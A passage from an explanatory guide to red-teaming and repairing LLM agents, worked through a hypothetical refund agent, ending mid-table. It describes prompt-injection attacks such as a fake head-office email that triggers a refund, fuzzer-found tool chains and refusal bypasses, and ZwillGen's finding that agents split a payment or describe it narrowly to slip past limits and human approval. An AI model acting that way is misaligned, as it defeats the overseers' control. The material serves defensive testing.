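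NVIDIA says its team tested several agents, most of them connected to a chat service, but does not say how many, how the team selected them or which models they used. It publishes no success rates or test protocol. The four weaknesses describe agents that the team managed to exploit, so they can't show how common each weakness is among agents in general. The recommended defences include one of NVIDIA's own products. The account is more useful for explaining how attackers use a misled model to do serious damage.

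ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a July account from a law firm that also tests AI products, reports several of the same problems, including safety rules that exist only in the prompt, tools with more power than their purpose requires, and credentials that too many components can read. It also warns that email, memory and messages from other agents can carry instructions into a system.

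ZwillGen's testers give an agent an objective but no method, then block the obvious route and watch whether it asks for help, stops or looks for a way around. They report that agents repeatedly took steps nobody had requested, including some outside the agents' assigned limits. Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to settle a 240-dollar complaint and `issue_refund` rejects the amount. The agent might then make two 120-dollar refunds. No attacker is involved, and the tool would allow both refunds if its code checked each payment separately.

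Human approval might not catch this either. ZwillGen found that agents may split an important action into ordinary-looking steps, or describe it too narrowly when they ask for approval. An employee may approve a request for 120 dollars without knowing about the other request.

The firm sorts its findings into security vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the system coordinates its steps, and design choices that affect security. These categories overlap, but they help decide who should respond. Splitting the refund is unsafe model behaviour, while applying the limit to each payment instead of each order is a design choice. Different people at the shop may be responsible for the two problems.

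ZwillGen gives no sample size or rates, so its account has much the same limits as NVIDIA's. Their agreement makes the pattern more believable, but it may partly reflect how red-teamers work. Anyone looking for the quickest way to cause damage will probably try exposed credentials and powerful tools early.

### How fuzzers find flaws in the surrounding code

Fuzzers give firmer numbers for flaws in code, at least in open-source agents. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, which looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, places where untrusted text reaches a dangerous function without an adequate check.

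In one agent, a document-search tool looked for a particular label in its input and passed the text after the label to `eval`, a function that runs text as program code. A user could therefore run their own code on the server with what sounded like an ordinary search request. The fault was in the tool, since the model had chosen the right one for the request.

AgentFuzz first analyses the agent's source code to find calls to dangerous functions and the paths that lead to them. A language model reads the names of the tools and functions along a path and writes a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz then runs the request and scores it on how well its meaning matches the tool's purpose and how close the run came to the dangerous call.

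If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request to fit the right one. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code stopped the run, AgentFuzz works out a value that would satisfy the condition and changes the request to match. In the search tool, that means adding the label. Once a request gets through, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it reaches the dangerous function.

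Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o. It examined 828 calls to dangerous functions and reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. The flaws had received 23 CVE identifiers (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) according to the paper's abstract, or 27 according to a later passage. An earlier program that analysed only the source code found 10 of the 34 flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

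The researchers needed no special technique to get past the model's refusals for 20 of the 34 flaws, and simple published techniques were enough for the other 14. They note that developers of ordinary software usually restrict dangerous input in code, while agent developers often just tell the model to reject it. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might refuse more of these requests, but the flaws would still be in the code.

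AgentFuzz probably missed more than the paper's 97% detection rate suggests, because that rate counts only flaws that at least one of the two programs found. The researchers also reviewed a random 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had judged safe, and one was vulnerable. If the same proportion held for all of the roughly 794 calls judged safe, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, though one positive case is consistent with anything from one to about fifty. In the missed case, the agent stored the attacker's text after one message and passed it to the dangerous function only after a second. The same could happen in any build with a memory.

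### Flaws that span several tools

Some flaws appear only when an agent uses tools together. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's machine.

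The refund agent could have a similar flaw. Suppose the shop writes its own version of `track_parcel`, which opens any tracking link it receives. A customer emails a link that points to a private page on the shop's network. The agent reads the email, `track_parcel` fetches the page, and `send_reply` sends the page's contents to the customer. Testing each tool separately would miss this flaw, because each tool works as intended.

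Like AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer works backwards from dangerous functions, but it also looks for earlier tools whose output could reach them, including through a file or database that one tool writes to and another reads later. It then writes a request that should make the agent use these tools in sequence, compares the agent's trace with the intended sequence and corrects the request where the two differ. These corrections raised the share of sequences it could get agents to carry out from 27% to 95%.

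Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 open-source agents with 998 tools between them. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents, and 302 of those flaws required more than one tool. The model's refusals again gave limited protection. The original attack inputs triggered the unsafe effect 18% of the time, and the versions ChainFuzzer reworded triggered it 89% of the time.

The total of 365 may overstate the repair work. For example, one correction to an unsafe tool could fix every sequence that ends in it. The two studies also don't show that agents got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the samples differed and ChainFuzzer searched for a broader set of flaws.

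Fuzzers can also generate requests that lead an agent to use excessive resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) introduces one such fuzzer, AgentDoS, which found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. For the shop, such an attack could mean a large bill or an agent that stops answering customers.

### Bugs in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on a framework, a shared library that handles common jobs such as interpreting the model's tool calls and managing memory. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three widely used frameworks. These frameworks have the same kinds of bugs as other software, such as faulty logic and badly handled errors. A bug in a framework can affect every agent that uses the faulty feature.

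Many of these bugs return a wrong result without crashing, so LogicHunter writes tests with a defined expected result. One test gives LangChain several tool calls of different types, requests the first call to a particular tool and checks that the right one comes back. If a bug like this made the refund agent's harness act on the wrong call, the testers might blame the model for a refund it never requested.

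When a result looks wrong, a language model reads the documentation and source code and runs further tests to check whether the framework has a bug or was just used incorrectly. This method had a precision of 91%, compared with 29% for the best method that judged from fixed information. Long and colleagues found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which the frameworks' developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

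| Fuzzer | What it tested | Flaws found | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 34 in 14 agents | The researchers showed that all 34 were exploitable |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 agents | 365 in 19 agents | The fuzzer reproduced each flaw and checked its effect |
| LogicHunter | 3 frameworks | 40 | Developers confirmed 30 |

Developers' confirmation is the strongest evidence that something is a bug, but the bugs LogicHunter found are not necessarily security flaws. The results from AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer relate more directly to attacks. Liu and colleagues selected popular projects that offered a web service, so their results may not represent the private agents companies build for themselves.

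### What the newest system cards report

System cards give developers' own test results for a model, sometimes with safeguards such as filters in place. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from the company's automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt.

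OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 red-teaming contests. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5%. For Sol it was 27.0%, but the card doesn't say whether Sol had safeguards on, so they may account for part of the improvement.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dates from July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The passage doesn't mention safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on agents that use a web browser in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were independent, the calculation in the previous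 section would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate.

Gray Swan launched an independent comparison of AI models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models did much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

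| Model | Source of the figure | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card | 15 | Not stated | 20.0% |
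| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's independent tracker | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% |

### Why the figures are not directly comparable

The table can't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant as Astra, because the results in the two cards aren't directly comparable. One card reports 20.0% for Sol and the other 27.0%, although both tests used Gray Swan attacks and allowed 15 attempts. The sets of attacks, the test software or the safeguards must have differed enough to matter. Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, but showing this would require testing both under the same conditions.

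Even the ranking of models can change between tests. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was therefore the least resistant. But in the passage that Schneier on Security quotes, Anthropic finds Sol the most resistant.

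OpenAI trained Astra with an automated red-teaming agent and used the same general approach in its internal tests, so the internal result may understate Astra's vulnerability. A success rate of 0.21% per attempt would produce at most about 3.1% over 15 independent attempts, well below the 8.5% in the Gray Swan test, so the Gray Swan attacks were apparently more effective against Astra than OpenAI's own.

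OpenAI's cards aren't fully comparable with one another either. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score too well for it to be informative.

Gray Swan's tracker avoids some of these problems by comparing many models on the same tests. It still measures only what those tests cover, and results in one area do little to predict results in another. Google's models led on prompt injection, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's took the top seven places on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task.

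### Why a good model score does not settle the safety of a build

Even with newer models, an agent's security still depends heavily on the rest of the build. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A team that saw only the second figure and built its own harness without equivalent safeguards could badly underestimate its agent's vulnerability.

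Safeguards vary in quality, so knowing that they are on isn't enough. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, the attack success rate was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The refund agent's email tools don't closely resemble either setting.

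Prompt-injection scores also leave out attacks that work without deceiving the model, such as an employee using an agent they should not have access to, or a search tool running part of a query as code. Nor do they measure how much a successful attack would cost. Two refund agents on the same model could have the same attack success rate, but if one can pay up to 200 dollars and the other up to 20,000, the same email could cause a hundred times as much damage through the second.

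## How does a finding become a repair that lasts?

The fake notice from head office led the refund agent to pay 180 dollars on a stranger's order, and the testers found a possible repair in every part of the build. To close the case, they have to reproduce the failure, find out what it depends on, decide how urgent it is and repair it. Then they have to show that the repair also stops attacks its designers didn't have in mind.

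### From a trace to a small failing case

The testers restore the ledger, inbox and memory to their state before the run, then send the same email to the same build. They repeat this several times because the model's output varies. If the notice works in 6 of 20 reruns, they should record the 30% rate with the trace, because they will need it to judge the repair.

Next they delete parts of the email one at a time until every remaining part is necessary for the failure. The story about the late lamp might make no difference, while the claim to come from head office and the stranger's order number both matter. Each shortened version needs about ten runs, because an attack that works 30% of the time has a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row. The oracle must keep checking for the same outcome, because an email that now leads the agent to refund the sender's own order exposes a different failure.

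The testers should also keep the full email, since its realistic details may get it past a filter that would stop the short version.

By now a fuzzer may have saved dozens of other emails that caused forbidden refunds. The testers can plan repairs by grouping these emails by the missing check. Every email that caused a refund on a stranger's order goes under the missing ownership check, whatever it said. For the retest, they should group the emails by technique, or how the text redirects the agent. A fake notice from head office and a fake message from a supervisor both rely on false authority, while an email claiming that the employee's task is already finished uses a different technique.

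### Rating severity

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage it can do. OWASP has built AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, on top of CVSS version 4.0. Huang (2026) dates AIVSS version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

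AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw is more dangerous in a system that can take actions. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool might expose records, while an agent with the same flaw might also email them to a competitor. Assessors therefore rate ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings below are one plausible assessment of the refund agent.

| Feature | Refund agent | Rating |
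|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays refunds without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Can move money, within limits | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Plain English drives its actions | 1 |
| Use of context | Relies on emails and order records | 0.5 |
| Unpredictability | Same email, different results | 1 |
| Opacity | Traces show actions but not all the reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistent memory | Keeps rules between sessions | 1 |
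| Changing identity | Always uses one account | 0 |
| Work with other agents | None | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | 0 |
| Total | | 5.5 |

The score then comes from two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong, validated protection. If the refund flaw had a CVSS score of 6.0, the uplift would be 4 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.1. The AIVSS score would then be 8.1, which would move the flaw from Medium to High.

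The uplift is largest for flaws that look minor on their own. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. For such cases, OWASP advises constraining the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy or memory, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This makes sense for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch, but less sense for a missing ownership check, which a few lines of code would fix.

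The same repair can lead to different scores depending on how the assessor records it. Requiring an employee to approve every refund could count as a loss of autonomy, which would lower the example's score only to 7.7 (High), or as strong mitigation, which would lower it to 5.4 (Medium). Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, a figure OWASP calls provisional. This caps the result at 6.7, so even a flaw that gives an attacker complete control could rank no higher than Medium.

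AIVSS may also do a poor job of separating severe findings from milder ones. CVSS alone spreads OWASP's ten examples across all four severity bands, but AIVSS, with no mitigation assumed, rates seven as Critical and three as High. OWASP warns against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band. It would help the shop to add an estimate of the most money an attacker could take before somebody noticed.

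### What each repair guarantees

The repairs open to the shop differ in what they can promise about the next attack.

| Repair | Effect on the fake notice | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | The model reads that policy never arrives by email | Nothing, since the model may still obey the notice |
| Filter | A classifier blocks the email if it looks like an injection | Nothing about text the classifier doesn't recognise |
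| Retraining | The model becomes less likely to obey such notices | Nothing, though the measured success rate may fall sharply |
| Narrower permissions | `issue_refund` rejects orders that don't belong to the sender | No refunds on strangers' orders through this tool, if the code is correct and the sender's address is genuine |
| Human approval | An employee sees the payment before it goes out | No payment without approval, but not that the employee notices the fraud |
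| Separation of untrusted text from decisions | The email can supply facts but cannot add steps | No steps or data transfers outside the plan and its rules |

Instructions take minutes to change and are worth improving, but they shouldn't be the only barrier. OWASP advises against relying solely on system prompts and other hidden context for authorisation, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

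Permissions give firmer protection, but only against the actions they cover. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor, which ran commands without asking if they were on an approved list. An attacker who altered the agent's working environment could therefore use an approved command to deliver hostile code without triggering a request for permission.

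The same article explains Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent that works without human approval should do no more than two of these things: read private data, take in text from untrusted sources, and send messages to the outside world. The refund agent does all three, so under the rule a person should be involved. Approval works best when the employee sees the order's owner, the destination account and the day's other refunds on that order, because an agent can split a payment or describe it misleadingly.

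### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which a team led by AgentDojo's Debenedetti proposed in 2025, limits what a hostile email can do even if it misleads a model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces the design to Willison's pattern of using two language models. One model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts values from untrusted text but cannot give the first model instructions.

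For the refund agent, the plan might be to read the email, extract an order number, look up the order, check the shop's rules and issue a refund if they allow it. The notice from head office cannot add a payment on another order, because the notice is never given to the planning model. But the notice could change the extracted order number, so the agent would take a permitted step with the attacker's data.

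CaMeL deals with this by labelling each value with its source and who may read it. The program that runs the plan checks these labels before each tool call. One rule might forbid sending money to an account number that came from an email, and another putting one customer's details in a reply to somebody else. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction could still make the agent send out secrets in a plausible message.

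These guarantees depend on the quality of the rules, and a false claim that a lamp arrived broken could still lead to a refund that every rule allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

The design also has difficulty with requests such as "Deal with the new message", because the right steps depend on what the message says. The shop could write a plan for each option on a short list, such as refund, replacement or question, and let the second model choose one. An attacker could then influence the choice but could not add an option to the list.

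### What repairs cost in completed tasks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind SSCBench, compared several of these repairs on AgentDojo. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The success and completion rates under attack are averages over five fixed attacks, each tried on 420 pairs of user and injection tasks.

| Repair | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack, of 97 |
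|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 60 |
| Mark tool output as data | 29.1% | 43.3% | 56 |
| Repeat the user's request | 17.1% | 49.1% | 59 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 62 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 62 |
| MELON (rerun with the user's request hidden) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 53 |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 56 |
| PIPETTE (retraining) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 63 |

The filters seem to have no drawbacks until somebody attacks. They discard the whole email or document they flag, including facts the agent needed, so with PromptGuard the agent completed only about a quarter of user tasks under attack. At the shop, a customer might never get an answer to a real complaint if the same email thread contained an injection.

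With CaMeL, the agent completed four fewer ordinary tasks on Qwen3-4B, but 40 instead of 39 on Llama 3.1 8B. Under attack, CaMeL lowered completion by about seven percentage points on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama. He and colleagues attribute such losses to blocked calls that legitimately depended on what a tool returned. Larger models might write better plans, but the comparison included only these two models.

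Differences of two or three tasks out of 97 could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that filters or retraining made the agent better at ordinary work. A user task counts as completed here even if the agent also carried out the attack, unlike in AgentDojo's own measure. The researchers were also testing their own method against rivals.

The table has no figures for human approval or for a narrow check like the shop's ownership rule. The check should block almost no legitimate refunds, except when customers write from a second address. Approval mostly takes employees' time, which the shop can estimate by counting refunds per day.

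### When more attacks produced a weaker repair

Retraining can be a good repair, but how well it works depends on the attacks the developers use. OpenAI hardens its browser agent by retraining it on attacks from a trained attacker. He et al. examined an assumption behind this practice, that an attacker with more successful attacks provides better training material.

They compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. According to *PISmith* (2026), RL-Hammer struggles when successes are rare and relies partly on practising against easier targets. PISmith, the newer program, is designed to address this weakness by keeping its output varied and giving more weight to informative attempts.

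Each attacker was trained on 560 pairs of tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Their totals were close against Llama 3.1 8B, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection, using two methods. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it tried the tasks and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attack.

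They tested every retrained model with three attacks that neither collection contained. One imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat, and the other two were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke. Its last column gives results for PIPETTE's own attacker, described below.

| Retrained model | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
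|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap, 19 against 11, is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Even the first would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two sets of results were independent. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better repair, though it only weakly supports the claim that a bigger collection usually makes the repair worse.

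The training method mattered at least as much as the collection of attacks. With PISmith's attacks, switching Qwen3-4B from reinforcement learning to supervised training reduced the broken tasks from 19 to 5, but it also reduced the ordinary tasks completed from 59 to 52 out of 97. The drop in ordinary tasks was larger for Llama, which completed only 15 after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, down from 39.

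### Why duplicates teach so little

He et al. suggest that both attackers kept reusing a few techniques. When an attacker is rewarded for every success, training does little to move it away from an approach that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by how much the text differs. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker earned the variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

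Retraining the refund agent on 7,000 versions of the notice from head office might likewise teach it to resist that notice and little else.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They converted each description into a vector x, a list of numbers representing its meaning. A program then looked for 32 reference vectors, collected in a table D, and tried to make each x close to Dγ, where γ is a list of weights that are mostly zero. Each description thus becomes a mixture of a few basic techniques, and two attacks with different wording can share the same mixture.

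Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully these basic techniques explained attacks from outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the early stages. The attackers kept succeeding but had stopped broadening the range of techniques they covered.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has checked the judging model against human labels, and the collections differed in size and how the programs sampled tasks. He et al. don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

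### How PIPETTE changes the attacker and the training

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. E is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A successful attack with E = 0.75 earns an extra 0.25, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The program compares six attempts at the same task. If all six succeed, the ordinary reward is the same for each, so the extra reward pushes the attacker towards the most original. PIPETTE updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gains little by returning to an earlier technique.

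This attacker also collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama. Quantity may therefore explain some of its advantage, although PISmith's results suggest that quantity alone isn't enough. Its coverage scores rose to about 0.60 and 0.77.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the defender differently. The model learns to check before each action whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned call serves the user's request. The refund agent would check whether the employee had authorised a refund on this order, regardless of what is written in the notice.

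A reward based only on the outcome gives a model zero both for obeying the attacker and for giving up, so it can't teach the model the difference. PIPETTE therefore scores each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes after reading an injection. It compares how likely the token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. A token three times as likely under the instruction to ignore scores log 3, about 1.1, and training makes it more likely. A token that is more likely under the instruction to obey gets a negative score.

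Adding these parts one at a time to Qwen3-4B's training showed what each contributed against the attack that imitates chat markers.

| Training on PIPETTE's attacks | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 60 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 58 |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 59 |
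| With the two checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 63 |

Most of the drop in attack success came from the outcome reward. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work during an attack, and the token scores may have recovered some of the lost performance on ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues also ran the two adaptive searches against three other models. The table shows the better search for each case.

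| Model | Tasks broken before PIPETTE, of 40 | After PIPETTE | After another retraining method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | 4 | Not tested |

With PIPETTE, Qwen3.6 27B completed 35 or 36 of 40 user tasks during these attacks, depending on the search, down from 39 without it. In ordinary work, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-OSS-20B each completed only one fewer task out of 97 with PIPETTE.

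The 40 test tasks are a hard but narrow sample. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on all tasks. The searches used a small attacking model, and a stronger attacker or a larger budget might break more. The largest defender had 27 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about frontier models. PIPETTE attacks the original model once and then retrains it, so it cannot find weaknesses that the retraining creates.

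Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* concludes that customers learn less from a vendor's count of successful attacks than from how many distinct techniques the vendor tried, how well its agent withstood an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts, and how much work the agent still finished.

### Retesting with attacks held back

After the repair, the testers send the original notice again and the agent rejects it. This check is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the repair worked, partly because the attack may have failed by chance. An attack that had worked 30% of the time would almost never fail 20 times in a row unless something had changed. But if it had worked only 5% of the time, 20 straight failures would happen about 36% of the time with no repair at all, and the testers would need 59 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%.

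To check whether the repair is too narrow, the testers need attacks that nobody used to design, train or adjust it. Running the same email again can't show this, because a filter may have learned only the phrase "head office", and a retrained model may have learned only the layout of the notice.

Before repair work begins, the team should set aside some of its attack emails to test the repair, dividing the collection by technique. If it split 300 emails at random, versions of the same fake notice would probably land in both halves, and a repair that recognised only that notice would look general. With 15 techniques, the team might use ten for the repair and hold back every email that uses the other five. The people making the repair shouldn't see the emails held back.

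The tasks used to test a repair should also differ from those used to develop it. He and colleagues trained on AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo and another benchmark, neither of which shared user or injection tasks with AgentDyn. The separation was incomplete because AgentDyn and AgentDojo share some tools, and some of their attacks have similar goals, such as moving money to an attacker's account. The shop could develop a repair using refunds for late parcels, then test it with held-back attacks in complaints about broken goods.

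Five techniques are too few for a strong claim. Even if all five fail, as many as 45% of similar techniques could still work (95% upper bound). The testers should therefore also run an adaptive attacker against the repaired build, as He and colleagues did, since it can look for weaknesses in the repair. They should include legitimate emails that resemble attacks, such as one from a customer quoting the shop's real refund policy, to check that the agent still answers them.

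A held-back attack is a fair test only once. If it succeeds and the developers adjust the repair in response, the repair has been fitted to that attack, and the next retest needs a new one.

A repair in code needs a different kind of test. The testers can call `issue_refund` directly, without involving the model, and pass it an order that belongs to someone else. They can also try a missing sender, two customers with the same name, and an address that differs only in capital letters.

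### Keeping the failure as a regression test

Once the repair passes, the original failure becomes a regression test. Its record should include the full and shortened emails, the starting state of the ledger and memory, the forbidden outcome and the success rate before the repair. The suite should also test a legitimate request for the same amount, because otherwise a build that refuses every refund would pass.

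Code checks should pass every time. For tests of the model's behaviour, the shop needs to set a fixed number of runs and a limit on failures. If the notice began working 30% of the time again, 20 runs per build would almost certainly be enough to catch it, but they could easily miss a rate of 5%.

The shop should rerun these tests whenever any part of the build changes. OWASP similarly recommends rescoring an agent's risks after changes to its models, tools or memory, and when new kinds of attack appear. The review board can then judge the current build instead of assuming an old repair still works.

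Each layer of protection needs its own regression test. Suppose a software update removes the ownership check, while a newer model happens to reject the notice. A test that only sends the email would still pass, and nobody would discover the missing check until someone wrote a more convincing email. A test that calls `issue_refund` directly would fail the first time it ran after the update.

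## What should a review board see, and when should it refuse a release?

The refund agent now has a corrected payment tool and a suite of regression tests. A review board, which has the authority to approve, restrict or refuse the release of a build, should decide whether the agent may handle real money. The testers know the agent's weaknesses best, but they shouldn't decide alone, because they don't answer for the shop's losses and a deadline may tempt them to call a finding minor.

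### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, so the group cannot stop a release on its own. A committee of the board of directors oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the directors' committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as its chair.

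Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a review process with more layers. The company's president and chief technology officer lead its Responsible AI Council, which consists of corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. The Council holds quarterly oversight meetings, so it can hardly examine every product. The Sensitive Uses programme more closely reviews systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, and over 30% of them involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. A separate AI Red Team carries out attacks.

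Reviewers and developers still share some of the work. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, but the team building the agent ran the custom evaluations. This is practical because developers know their product, but it also means that reviewers should read some of the traces themselves. Microsoft publicly described "a higher degree of resistance" without giving any rates, and a board should not accept a summary like that.

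A board's independence also depends on the people who supply its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Whoever is right, a board that relies on one internal team should know who can disband it.

Companies can also share a review board. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's October 2023 description of a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before their first release. The shop has no such influence over its model supplier, so its own board has to judge the finished agent.

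A board of four people would probably be enough: the head of finance, the support manager, someone who understands security, and someone with no stake in the project. The developers and testers would present evidence and answer questions but not vote. The board also needs a way to enforce its decision. For example, the head of finance could keep the production key for the payment service until the board has signed off on the release.

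### The evidence file

The board should receive the evidence before it meets, and the evidence should show what the testers did and did not do.

| Evidence | What the refund agent's file should contain | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
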